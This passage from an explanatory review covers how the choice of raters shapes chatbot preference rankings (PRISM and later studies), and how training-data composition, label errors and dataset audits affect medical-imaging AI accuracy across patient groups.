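*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) tests a simpler kind of influence, in which people choose among existing chatbots and no model is retrained. In the study, 1,500 people born in 75 countries completed a survey about themselves and what they wanted from a chatbot. Of these, 1,396 then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in November and December 2023. The researchers asked each person for two conversations on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

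The researchers recruited about 300 people in each of Britain and the United States, aiming to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity, but the final samples somewhat missed those targets. Elsewhere they ran 33 separate national studies so that countries with many online workers wouldn't dominate the sample. All participants spoke English, and the sample was still disproportionately White, Western and educated.

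Participants mostly agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They were divided on whether a chatbot should reflect their values, and their ratings for this varied widely around an average of 54. Their identities also somewhat influenced what they discussed. For example, older people talked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region.

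The models' ranking changed with the topic and the participants. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, did well on controversial subjects and poorly in unguided conversations, while Claude 2 did the opposite. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, a small Llama model fell seven places among people born in Asia, and Mistral-7B rose seven places among people born in Africa. However, PRISM had only 57 participants born in Asia and 114 born in Africa. Kirk and colleagues found that even random samples of 100 people were too noisy to clearly separate the top ten models, so some of the regional differences are probably due to chance.

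The researchers also used the recorded ratings to simulate a small group choosing one model for everybody. They drew people from the British or American sample, found the model those people rated highest on average, and checked how the wider population had rated it. They did this with representative groups of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people, and with groups of 100 who were all men, all White or all aged 45 or over.

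Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that the wider population liked less. In the American sample, 100 men generally made a worse choice for the population than a representative group of 100 did. A group of 100 White people did slightly better than a representative group on the whole population's average rating, but their choice was worse for people who were not White, which the average alone would not show.

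The most popular model in the American sample had a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when it appeared with three others. Even if a perfectly representative panel chose one model for everyone, most people would therefore get a model that was not their favourite.

### Newer rankings

PRISM's model rankings are out of date, since all 21 models are from 2023 or earlier. Cohere's Command came first and GPT-4 Turbo fifth, but these results can't be used to judge either company's current models. PRISM's finding that the ranking depended on the raters and the topics is still useful.

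Newer datasets are larger but cover fewer countries. Zhang and colleagues collected a dataset in several languages from five countries, in which more than one person judged the same prompts. It also includes written explanations of their choices. Shared prompts address a weakness of PRISM. Its participants chose what to discuss, so a difference between two groups' ratings may come from their choice of subjects.

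*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) compared 28 models using 23,404 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants sent the same messages to two unnamed models, then chose the better one or declared a tie. The researchers used post-stratification to adjust the results to census data. They work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and has a commercial interest in showing that careful recruitment matters.

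Age affected the ranking most. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 or over, and in Britain it fell from second to tenth. Chance would shift the ranks for all three traits, so the larger shift for age is probably real. Individual participants' quirks are also unlikely to explain it, because the data contain only about one comparison per participant. But many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a change of two or three places can reflect a very small difference in preference.

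These rankings show which model people prefer overall but are much less informative about safety. Participants declared a tie 65% of the time when asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% when asked to choose an overall winner. Most conversations were requests for information on subjects such as health, sport and cooking, and such requests rarely give a chatbot the chance to act unsafely. Petrova and colleagues recommend testing trust, ethics and safety with conversations designed to bring them out.

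## In medical imaging, how does the make-up of training data affect accuracy for each group of patients?

In medical imaging, the equivalent of tuning a chatbot on women's or men's ratings is changing whose scans a model learns from. Audits of archives and marketed products can reveal accuracy gaps between groups of patients, but finding the cause usually takes an experiment that changes one thing at a time.

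### Chest X-rays with different shares of women

Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) ran the experiment that began this line of research, reported in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*. They used 112,120 chest X-rays from about 31,000 patients, released by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and labelled for 14 conditions such as pneumonia. They trained models on sets in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images came from women, and tested each model on men and women separately. The training sets were all the same size, and the male and female images included equal numbers of cases of each disease. They repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of the data.

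They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with the disease than to a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1.

Models trained on only one sex did consistently worse on the other. Even when a sex made up a quarter of the training images, average AUC for that sex was significantly lower than with a balanced set. But models trained on a balanced set did about as well on each sex as models trained only on that sex, so replacing half the women in an all-female set with men reduced accuracy for women little, if at all. The results were similar with two other types of neural network and with CheXpert, a second large collection of X-rays.

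### Why later studies disagree

Álvarez-Rodríguez, de Moura and colleagues (2022), in *Does imbalance in chest X-ray datasets produce biased deep learning approaches*, trained models to detect COVID-19 using 11 different mixes of images from men and women, and found that the mix had only slight effects. Training on a single age range had a more consistent but still modest effect. However, all the COVID-19 images came from one hospital group and all the others from a different collection. A model could do well partly by recognising the source of an image, which would hide an effect of sex.

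Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, used the same two X-ray collections as Larrazabal and colleagues. They took one X-ray per patient, because some patients had more than a hundred, and trained models on sets with 0%, 50% or 100% women. The models detected a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) better in men in the NIH collection, even when trained only on women, but better in women in CheXpert.

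Anatomy can't easily explain a gap that changes direction. According to *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024), breast tissue can cast a shadow over the lower lungs that makes X-rays harder to read even for radiologists. But the gap remained when Weng and colleagues cropped out the lower two-fifths of every image. They also tested models trained on each collection with images from the other. Large gaps for collapsed lungs appeared only when the test images came from the NIH, so the cause is probably in those images or their labels.

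Chest drains are one possible explanation for differences in accuracy between men and women. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, which is visible on an X-ray. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that in both collections, models were more likely to miss a collapsed lung if there was no drain. If men with a collapsed lung in a test set are more likely than women to already have a drain, the model will look better at diagnosing men.

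Studies also disagree because they measure different things. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) trained models to recognise X-rays with nothing wrong. The models' AUC and calibration did not differ significantly between Black and White patients. At a shared cut-off, however, the models wrongly cleared a larger share of the Black patients who had something wrong than of the White patients who did. A model can rank patients equally well within each group but give one group systematically different scores, and AUC calculated within a group can't detect this. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) cites two other studies in which models ranked patients similarly well within each group but had different error rates.

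### When a group's share matters

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, offer a more general explanation. A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer uses these to make a decision. They hypothesise that a group's share of the training data matters more when its features differ more from those of other groups with the same diagnosis. If sick women and sick men have similar features, and healthy women and healthy men do too, the network can learn to make the diagnosis from images of either sex.

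They illustrated this with red and green handwritten digits, which a model had to classify as odd or even. The share of red digits in the later training data had almost no effect on accuracy for red digits. But when they reduced the share of digits under 5, accuracy on those digits dropped sharply. The features barely separated the colours but clearly separated low digits from high ones.

Alloula and colleagues also proved a limit on how much a group's share can matter. Let $\varepsilon$ be the total variation distance between two groups with the same diagnosis, which is the largest difference in the probability that their features fall in any given region. For two models trained on different mixes of the groups, the accuracies on group $a$ satisfy

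$$|\text{Acc}_1(a) - \text{Acc}_2(a)| \le 2\varepsilon + |\text{Acc}_1 - \text{Acc}_2|,$$

where the last term is the difference in overall accuracy. Each model is right for some regions of the features, and among people with the same diagnosis, the share of a group in those regions can differ from everyone's share by at most $\varepsilon$. With two models, the allowance is $2\varepsilon$.

The proof assumes a yes-or-no task, features that stay fixed while the last layer is trained, and the same test population for both models. The disease must also be equally common in both groups, unless accuracy is measured separately for sick and healthy people. Otherwise, a model that classifies more people as sick could gain accuracy in one group and lose it in the other, even with identical features.

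The theorem guarantees a small effect when separation is low, but it doesn't guarantee a large effect when separation is high. Its limit is also loose, since at the measured distance between red and green digits (about 0.085, roughly what random groups produce) it allows a change of 17 percentage points, and almost none occurred. The practical support for the hypothesis therefore comes mainly from experiments.

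One study used chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and online comments labelled for toxicity. For each trait, such as age, the researchers trained models on 11 mixes of data, varying one group's share from 0% to 100% while keeping the total amount of data the same. In the X-ray data, accuracy for older patients was the same whether or not the training images included any older patients. For skin lesions, accuracy on images from one source was almost 10% lower when the training set had none from that source. Neither a group's rarity in the original training data nor poor initial accuracy reliably predicted whether more examples would help. Separation between groups was a better predictor, and it still correlated with the effect of a group's share when the researchers retrained the whole network (correlations of 0.33 to 0.93).

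Before collecting data, a team can check which patient traits to balance. It uses the model it plans to adapt to extract features from a modest labelled sample with known traits, then measures the distance between groups within each diagnosis. Small samples inflate this distance, so the team compares it with the distance between random groups of the same size. Traits whose groups are clearly further apart than the random groups are worth balancing. For the others, the money may be better spent on more images or better labels.

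Alloula and colleagues tried this on two large radiology models. The features separated patients most by type of imaging, such as the angle of the X-ray, followed by age, ethnicity and gender. As predicted, balancing the type of imaging raised average accuracy by two or three points, while balancing gender or race did little. The check can't show whether the labels are right, and a broad category such as "non-white" may hide a smaller group that does need more data. The team still needs enough test images from every group to measure the result.

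### Skin tone and rare diseases

*Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a set of 656 photographs from Stanford clinics of skin lesions that biopsies had shown to be benign or malignant. The set has 208 images of light skin (the two lightest types on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale) and 207 of dark skin (the two darkest), and the rest show skin types in between. The researchers matched the light and dark images by date, patients' age and sex, and numbers of benign and malignant lesions.

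The AUCs of three existing models fell from around 0.9 on their own test data to between 0.56 and 0.67 on DDI, and all three models did worse on dark skin than on light. Fine-tuning two of them (training them further) on part of DDI closed the gap between dark and light skin when they were tested on the rest.

| AUC on light / dark skin | All diseases | Common diseases only | All diseases, after fine-tuning |
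|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 / 0.55 | 0.68 / 0.70 | Not possible |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 / 0.50 | 0.64 / 0.55 | 0.72 / 0.74 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 0.75 / 0.62 | 0.74 / 0.77 |
| Three dermatologists | 0.75 / 0.62 | 0.80 / 0.81 | Not applicable |

The two groups of images differ in how common the cancers are, as well as in skin tone. Of the 49 cancers on light skin, 42 were common types, compared with 16 of the 48 on dark skin. When the researchers couldn't find an exact match, they had accepted a similar diagnosis. When the comparison was limited to common diseases, the gap disappeared for ModelDerm and the dermatologists but remained for the other two models. Sixteen cancers are too few to determine how much of the original gap came from the rarer types.

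The cut-off for classifying a lesion as cancer also contributes to the gap between skin tones. DeepDerm detected 69% of cancers on light skin and 23% on dark skin, but it also wrongly flagged fewer benign lesions on dark skin (32%, compared with 62% on light skin). On dark skin, it was worse at distinguishing cancers from benign lesions and also less likely to classify any lesion as cancer.

The fine-tuning result is encouraging because three training methods designed to reduce gaps between groups had failed on DeepDerm's original data. But fine-tuning on DDI exposed the models to images of dark skin, rare diseases and Stanford's style of photography all at once. A comparison with models tuned only on DDI's light-skin images would show how much the dark-skin images contributed. Each test split also contained only about ten cancers on dark skin.

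Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, tried to separate the two causes. They trained a model on images mostly of cancerous or potentially cancerous growths, then tested how well its features could sort other skin conditions, such as infections. Balanced accuracy (the average across categories) fell from 0.62 to 0.21. In DDI, the gap between the best and worst skin-tone groups was 0.10 to 0.18 across four models, and the cancer model did worst on the lightest skin.

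The comparison supports collecting a wider range of diseases, but it doesn't show that skin tone is unimportant. The disease test had seven or eight categories and the skin-tone test only two, so the two effect sizes aren't directly comparable. Each skin-tone group had only 55 to 77 test images. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis, estimates that AUC is 0.07 lower on darker skin.

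Equal numbers of images from each group may also not be enough if the task is harder for one group. In the small study *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations*, researchers trained one model on images of lighter skin and another on the same number of images of darker skin. The lighter-skin model was more accurate.

Progress is hard to measure because test sets remain small. *Controllable Generation of Diverse Dermatological Imagery for Fair and Efficient Malignancy Classification* (2026) added synthetic images to the training data, but each of its DDI tests had only 41 images of dark skin. An accuracy of 80% on 41 images has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* also notes that the Fitzpatrick scale was never meant to be a general measure of skin tone.

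### From a radiologist's report to a label

Most labels in the large X-ray collections come from the reports radiologists write for patients' doctors, not from biopsies or a second look at the images. A program later turns each report into labels. The CheXpert labeller, for example, searches a report for 14 findings and uses rules to classify each as confirmed, ruled out or uncertain. Researchers must then decide how to treat the uncertain cases, which Larrazabal and colleagues counted as negative.

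The labelling program can misread the radiologist's report. Weng and colleagues describe reports that say only "no change from previous", which a program can record as "no finding" even if the patient has been ill for months. Compared with radiologists' own labels, the program's "no finding" label had an F1 score of 0.77 on CheXpert and 0.54 on MIMIC-CXR, another large collection. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that programs also tend to label a whole examination, so an image can carry a label for something visible only in another image from the same examination.

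Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues had a radiologist check 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the program had labelled "no finding". The quality of the labels differed by age but not by sex or ethnicity. This makes it less likely that the program caused the gaps between men and women, but the radiologist checked only whether it had read the reports correctly. If the radiologist who originally wrote a report had missed the disease, the label would be wrong even if the program had read the report correctly.

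Suppose 100 women in a dataset have a disease, but their doctors missed it in 25 of them, so the reference labels show only 75 cases. A dataset with ten times as many women from the same hospitals would have 750 recorded cases and 250 missed ones, and the model would learn the same error with more confidence. Testing the model against the same kind of labels would not reveal the problem, because a model that repeated the doctors' mistakes would score 100%, while one that found all 100 original cases would appear to raise 25 false alarms.

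Noisy labels make audits of under-diagnosis hard to interpret. A widely cited analysis by Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that X-ray models missed disease more often in patients who were female, young, Black, Hispanic or insured by Medicaid. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022) that with labels this noisy, nobody can separate a fault in the model from a fault in the data, though they did not suggest that the models were fair.

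*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports that uncertain labels in CheXpert are not concentrated in any group of patients and concludes that label noise is probably not a major cause of gaps in accuracy between groups. This is weak evidence about under-diagnosis, because a radiologist who overlooks a disease doesn't write that they are uncertain about it.

### How doctors' experience affects labels

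DDI allows a more direct check because it includes biopsy results. Three dermatologists judged each photograph, and Daneshjou and colleagues took the majority vote. According to the paper's table, the majority correctly identified 84% of cancers on light skin and 40% on dark skin. (The main text gives 72% and 59%, but the reported p-value fits only the figures in the table.) If the majority vote had been the reference label, as it is in many skin datasets, 60% of the cancers on dark skin would have been labelled benign, compared with 16% on light skin.

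The rarity of the dark-skin cancers explains part of this. Among common cancers, the dermatologists caught 93% on light skin and 62% on dark skin, although their AUC was about the same for both. Like DeepDerm, they seem to have been less likely to call a lesion malignant on dark skin. They saw only photographs, so the figures don't measure how well they diagnose patients in person.

Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, tested many more doctors, with 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors. The doctors viewed images from a set covering 46 skin diseases and could suggest up to three diagnoses for each image. Dermatologists included the correct diagnosis 38% of the time and primary-care doctors 19%. Both groups were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin, although for dermatologists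 the difference was clear only in their first choice.

Primary-care doctors who said they saw mostly or only white patients were seven points less accurate on dark skin than on light. The researchers found no significant effect of patient mix among dermatologists. Suggestions from an AI system raised the accuracy of both groups of doctors by more than a third, but widened the gap in primary-care doctors' accuracy between light and dark skin, even though the system was about equally accurate on all skin tones.

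Specialist training can matter more than either of these differences. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of doctors diagnosing melanoma with a dermatoscope, a lit magnifier for examining skin. Experienced dermatologists detected 86% of melanomas, inexperienced ones 78% and primary-care doctors about 50%, though primary-care doctors also raised the fewest false alarms. If some patients can see only a primary-care doctor, their records will probably contain more missed melanomas, even if each doctor treats all patients alike.

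Datasets of biopsied lesions still depend on doctors' judgment, because doctors decide which lesions to biopsy. The dermatologists tested by Groh and colleagues were less likely to recommend a biopsy for a rare, potentially fatal skin lymphoma when it appeared on dark skin. A dataset limited to biopsied lesions can therefore have correct labels but lack the cases that doctors failed to suspect.

### Experiments that change only the labels

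Researchers can separate the effect of wrong labels from the effect of having too few patients by keeping every image and deliberately changing some labels. In *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) used skin, eye and chest images and relabelled a random 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy. They then trained models on the altered data and tested them against the original labels.

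The damage depends on whether an image reveals the patient's group. For an image $x$ and groups $a$, the chance that the training label says "disease" is

$$P_{\text{train}}(\text{disease} \mid x) = \sum_a P_{\text{train}}(\text{disease} \mid x, a)\,P(a \mid x).$$

If two groups are equally large and a quarter of the diseased cases in one are labelled healthy, the effect on a model depends on whether the images reveal a patient's group. Where an image reveals the group and has a true 60% chance of showing disease, a model that learns the labels perfectly gives 45% for a patient in the mislabelled group and 60% for a patient in the other. With a cut-off of 50%, it misses disease only in the mislabelled group. If the image reveals nothing about the group, the model gives both patients 52.5% and flags both. It would give 48% for an image with a true chance of 55%, and so miss disease in both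 groups, and comparing the groups would not reveal the error.

The experiments broadly matched this. A separate model predicted a patient's sex almost perfectly from chest X-rays (AUC of 0.98 or more) but poorly from photographs of the retina (0.64). The wrong labels reduced accuracy, mainly for the mislabelled group, when the groups were easy to tell apart, but caused no significant loss when they were hard to tell apart.

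This fits with Alloula and colleagues' finding that balancing the training data by gender made little difference for chest X-rays. A patient's sex can be clear from an X-ray even if the signs of disease look much the same in women and men. Wrong labels for women may therefore do more harm than having too few women in the data, though the two papers used different models and tasks.

Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, also examined the choice of cut-off. They trained models to recognise dense breast tissue in mammograms and grouped the images by the make of the scanner, which a model can identify perfectly. They also made a group from a random third of the images, which no model can tell apart from the rest. In one group at a time, they relabelled 30% of the patients in the second-densest category as not dense.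 They then set the cut-off so that the model would wrongly flag 10% of non-dense images in a validation set (data held back for such decisions). The labels in that set were either correct or contained the same error.

| Mislabelled group | Share of images | Dense images detected in that group, all labels correct | Wrong training labels, correct validation labels | Wrong labels in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
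| Fujifilm scanners | 2.7% | 92.3% | 75.0% | 72.8% |
| GE scanners | 8.3% | 91.4% | 78.0% | 72.6% |
| Hologic scanners | 89.0% | 91.5% | 89.8% | 51.8% |
| Random third | 33.3% | 91.6% | 91.0% | 82.6% |

When the validation labels are wrong, many correctly flagged images count as false alarms, so the cut-off has to rise to bring the apparent false-alarm rate back to 10%. Correct validation labels undid nearly all the damage for Hologic scanners and the random third. They couldn't do this for the two small groups, because the same cut-off applied to every image and was largely determined by Hologic's images. Real under-diagnosis may follow a different pattern, since doctors don't miss cases at random and are more likely to miss subtle ones.

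### What carries over to safety ratings

A group's share of a safety dataset should affect accuracy in much the same way. Alloula and colleagues also tested toxic comments, which are close to safety data, and there too, how well the model's features separated the groups predicted how much a group's share mattered. The features separated comments from before and after 2017 no better than they separated random groups, so balancing the years would probably achieve little. The money would be better spent on data in a dialect or language that the model represents differently.

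Groups of raters are more like Stanley and colleagues' random third, because nothing in a conversation shows who will label it. Unless developers give the model information about the rater, it can't learn one standard from women and another from men. It learns a blend of the two and applies it to every user, so comparing its accuracy between groups of users won't reveal that the rater pool was skewed. However, the model can learn rater errors that are tied to recognisable content. If raters often misread comments in one dialect as abusive, the model can learn to make that mistake for that dialect alone.

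Adding more X-rays from women whose doctors miss a disease repeats the doctors' error in the labels, whereas adding safety raters from a missing group supplies that group's opinions. But safety rating has the same problem as X-rays on factual questions, such as whether a dose of painkillers is dangerous, because more raters who don't know the answer won't correct the label.

A safety filter also needs a cut-off, so wrong labels in its validation set can make it miss harmful content, just as they made the mammogram models miss dense tissue. A small validation set labelled by experts could prevent much of this for factual harms, but the cut-off for contested content would still depend on who the raters are.

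## What do audits of medical imaging datasets and products find?

"Audit" can mean two different checks. A composition audit compares the patients in a dataset with a population, and might find that too few of them are Black or over 80. A performance audit compares a finished system's accuracy across groups of patients. Neither result implies the other. In X-ray experiments by Alloula and colleagues, a model was just as accurate for older patients when its training data included none of them. Wrong diagnoses in the training data can also harm a group that is well represented.

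### Who is in the archives?

The Cancer Imaging Archive is the largest public collection of cancer scans, and hundreds of papers have used it to develop algorithms. Dulaney and Virostko (2024), in *Disparities in the Demographic Composition of The Cancer Imaging Archive*, examined the 189 studies it held in April 2023. Ten were of animals, eight did not concern cancer or mixed several types, and 88 gave no demographic information. That left 83 studies with 50,091 patients, whom the researchers compared with people diagnosed with cancer in the United States. For each group, they calculated

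$$\frac{\text{share of the archive} - \text{share of US cancer patients}}{\text{share of US cancer patients}}.$$

| Group | Difference from its share of US cancer patients |
|---|---|
| American Indian and Alaska Native | −47.7% |
| Black | −35.8% |
| Hispanic | −14.7% |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | +3.8% |
| White | +5.3% |
| Women | +8.3% |

These are relative differences, so if a group made up 10% of cancer patients, a difference of −35.8% would mean it made up 6.4% of the archive. The median age of the archive's patients was also almost seven years below the median age at diagnosis.

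The overall figures depend heavily on one study. The National Lung Screening Trial supplied 93% of the lung patients and more than half of all patients in the audit. A screening trial recruits people without a diagnosis, and most of them turn out not to have cancer. Comparing them with cancer patients may explain part of the age gap and perhaps some of the other differences.

The figures also vary by type of cancer. The share of Black patients was 31% above expectation in the breast cancer studies and 59% below it in the lung cancer studies. Women were overrepresented overall largely because cancers of the breast, uterus, ovaries and cervix made up 27% of the archive and prostate cancer made up 0.1%. Men were overrepresented in the lung cancer studies. The skin cancer studies recorded no Black, Hispanic or American Indian patients. A developer who plans to train on one of these collections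 needs that collection's figures, because the archive's average could be badly misleading.

### Tracking an archive as it grows

The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), hosted at the University of Chicago, began collecting scans for COVID-19 research in August 2021. By April 2023 its open collection included over 55,000 patients from nine sites. In *Longitudinal assessment of demographic representativeness in the Medical Imaging and Data Resource*, Whitney, Baughan and colleagues (2023) measured the collection's demographic composition each time a new batch arrived. They compared all patients to the 2020 US census, and COVID-19 patients to national case counts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

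Their measure, the Jensen-Shannon distance, reduces a whole set of shares to one number. Let $S(x)$ and $T(x)$ be the shares of category $x$ in the dataset and the population, and let $M$ be the average of the two. Then

$$D(S\|M) = \sum_x S(x)\log_2\frac{S(x)}{M(x)}, \qquad \text{distance} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D(S\|M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D(T\|M)}.$$

The distance is 0 if the dataset and the population have identical shares of each category and 1 if they have no category in common. For example, a dataset that is 60% male has a distance of 0.085 from a population that is half male.

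By age, the collection stayed about equally close to its comparison populations throughout. By sex, ethnicity, and race and ethnicity combined, the full collection was closer to the census than its COVID-19 patients were to the CDC's cases. By race, these two distances became almost equal in August 2022. Black patients made up a substantially larger share of the collection than of either comparison population, so an archive can overrepresent a group that people usually worry is underrepresented.

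A single distance can't show which group is underrepresented. A dataset in which a group makes up 5% of the patients instead of 10% has a distance of 0.081, about the same as the dataset with 60% men. The participation-to-prevalence ratio, which is used in clinical trials, distinguishes the two cases by dividing a group's share of the sample by its share of the people with the disease. In the dataset with 60% men, the ratios would be 1.2 for men and 0.8 for women, while the group with 5% instead of 10% has a ratio of 0.5. According to an earlier version of the paper by Whitney and colleagues, researchers usually accept ratios from 0.8 to 1.2, but this range seems somewhat ad hoc. By that standard, the ratio of 0.85 for Hispanic patients in The Cancer Imaging Archive would be acceptable, but the ratio of 0.64 for Black patients would be too low.

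The distance calculation may also understate the absence of small groups. Whitney and colleagues write that they summed only over categories in which both groups were non-zero. If those two groups are the dataset and the population, the calculation skips any category that is absent from the dataset. Leaving out a category that makes up 2% of the population would then give a distance of 0.009, compared with 0.10 under the standard formula.

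### Missing records

The CDC's counts lack the patient's race in over 30% of cases and ethnicity in over 40%. In MIDRC, race is missing for about 10%. Whitney and colleagues attribute much of the distance in ethnicity to these gaps, and they appear to have treated "not reported" as a separate category. If 20% of the people with a known ethnicity were Hispanic in both sources, but ethnicity were missing from 40% of records in one and 10% in the other, the distance would be 0.30. That is more than three times the distance for the dataset with 60% men, even though the patients with a known ethnicity have the same mix in both sources.

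Dulaney and Virostko instead left out patients whose race or ethnicity was unknown, as many audits do. This gives the right shares only if the unknown patients have the same racial and ethnic mix as the known ones. If 40% of patients have no recorded ethnicity and 20% of the rest are Hispanic, the true Hispanic share could be from 12% to 52%.

Only 54 of the archive's 179 human studies recorded race, and 44 recorded ethnicity. Some of the missing data probably exist, because the US National Institutes of Health funded many of the studies and requires researchers to report participants' sex, race and ethnicity. Reporting had improved significantly since 2011.

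### Residents, patients or people who were scanned?

How underrepresented a group appears can vary several-fold with the comparison population. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* (2025) reports that children were 4,558 of 489,743 patients (0.9%) in the public datasets that gave enough information on age. An earlier version of the paper compared this with children's 22% share of US residents, which suggests underrepresentation by a factor of 24. The later version used their 4% share of scans performed in seven US health systems, which reduces the factor to about four.

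For a system that will read scans, it makes more sense to compare a dataset with scans than with the census, though this particular comparison is slightly uneven because it compares a share of patients with a share of examinations. A census comparison is mainly useful for judging who benefits from public research data. It gives little indication of whether a dataset resembles the patients a hospital sees, because most diseases are not spread evenly across the population.

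Matching a dataset to the people who were scanned also has a drawback, because access to scans is unequal. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems* (Ojukwu, Mamah and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which Black and Hispanic patients in US emergency departments were less likely than White patients to get a scan. A dataset could match the scanned population perfectly and still omit people whose doctors should have ordered a scan. Comparing the dataset with everyone who has the disease, as Dulaney and Virostko did, can reveal that omission.

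Having few patients from some groups also limits performance audits. *Machine learning evaluation of pneumonia severity* (2025) describes a test of several models on MIDRC X-rays from 814 patients in 19 demographic groups. The analysis excluded two groups because they contained only two and three patients. Another group had 31 patients, so an accuracy near 90% for that group would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

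### What studies of commercial products report

In *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) looked for performance results by demographic group in published tests of radiology products. They found 545 studies of 252 products, published between 2010 and November 2024.

| Trait | Studies giving numbers of patients by group | Studies giving results by group | Studies giving both |
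|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 366 | 62 | 59 |
| Age | 79 | 67 | 40 |
| Race or ethnicity | 45 | 9 | 8 |
| Any of these | 392 | 83 | 77 |

Only 77 of the 545 studies (14%) reported a subgroup's accuracy along with its number of patients, and the accuracy means little without that number. Ninety-two of the studies could not have compared results by sex because they concerned organs such as the breast or prostate. Over half of the products had a single study, while the most studied one, a chest X-ray reader called Lunit Insight CXR, had 34, of which 16 gave results for some subgroup.

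Subgroup reporting did not clearly improve over time. The odds that a study reported subgroup results rose by an estimated 4% a year, with a 95% interval from a 4% fall to a 13% rise. A rise of 13% a year would more than triple the odds in a decade, so the data don't rule out substantial progress. Studies sponsored by manufacturers were about as likely as others to report subgroup results, but that estimate is also imprecise.

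Missing results are not evidence that a product works badly for anyone. Most of these studies were designed to measure overall accuracy, and regulators have not required companies to publish the evidence behind an approval.

### How low could one group's score be?

An overall score sets a limit on how badly a system can do for one group. If a group makes up a share $x$ of the patients, the overall score is a weighted average:

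$$S_{\text{overall}} = x\,S_{\text{group}} + (1-x)\,S_{\text{others}}.$$

The group's score is lowest when the system is right about everyone else, so that $S_{\text{others}} = 1$. Solving for the group gives

$$S_{\min} = 1 - \frac{1 - S_{\text{overall}}}{x}.$$

Walston and colleagues illustrate this with Lunit Insight CXR, whose sensitivity averaged 84% across 64 published results. Women averaged 47% of the patients, so sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%. In a test with 100 sick patients, 47 of them women, the system would miss 16. If all 16 were women, it would have found 31 of the 47 women.

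However, sensitivity is measured only on people who have the disease, so $x$ should be the group's share of the sick patients. Walston and colleagues used women's share of everyone tested. If women were 47% of everyone tested but only 30% of the sick patients, the test's sensitivity for women could be as low as 47%. For specificity (the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears), $x$ should be the group's share of the healthy patients.

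The limit becomes useless for small groups. In the datasets that reported ethnicity, Asian patients typically made up 14%. If they also made up 14% of the sick patients, a system could miss every one of them and still have an overall sensitivity as high as 86%. This is unlikely, since at 86% every error would have to fall on one group, but the overall score can't rule it out. Higher scores rule out more. With 98% overall sensitivity, the sensitivity for a group with 47% of the sick patients can't be lower than about 96%.

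### How many patients a comparison needs

Reporting results by group helps only if the groups are large enough. To estimate a sensitivity $p$ with a margin of error $h$, a study needs roughly

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{h^2}$$

patients who have the disease. Walston and colleagues used tuberculosis as their example. *Evaluation of C reactive protein and computer aided analysis* (2024), a study of adults with symptoms in Lesotho and South Africa, cites the World Health Organization's target of over 90% sensitivity for a tool that decides who needs further tests. With $p = 0.9$ and $h = 0.05$, the formula gives 138. Walston and colleagues used a more exact method, the Wilson interval, and report 139 for each sex. If a tenth of the people tested have tuberculosis, that means 1,399 men and 1,399 women.

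Walston and colleagues report in their text that 139 of the 1,232 patients in the Lesotho and South Africa study had tuberculosis, but their table lists 10%, or about 123. Either figure is about half the number needed for both sexes combined. By the same standard, 14 of the 21 tuberculosis datasets they examined were too small.

A large dataset can still be too small if few of its patients have the disease. One of the 14 had 3,047 patients, more than the 2,798 that would be enough if a tenth had tuberculosis. But only about 0.2% had it, so the study would have needed about 85,000 people of each sex. The calculation assumes the disease is equally common in men and women. If it is rarer among the women in a study, the study needs more women.

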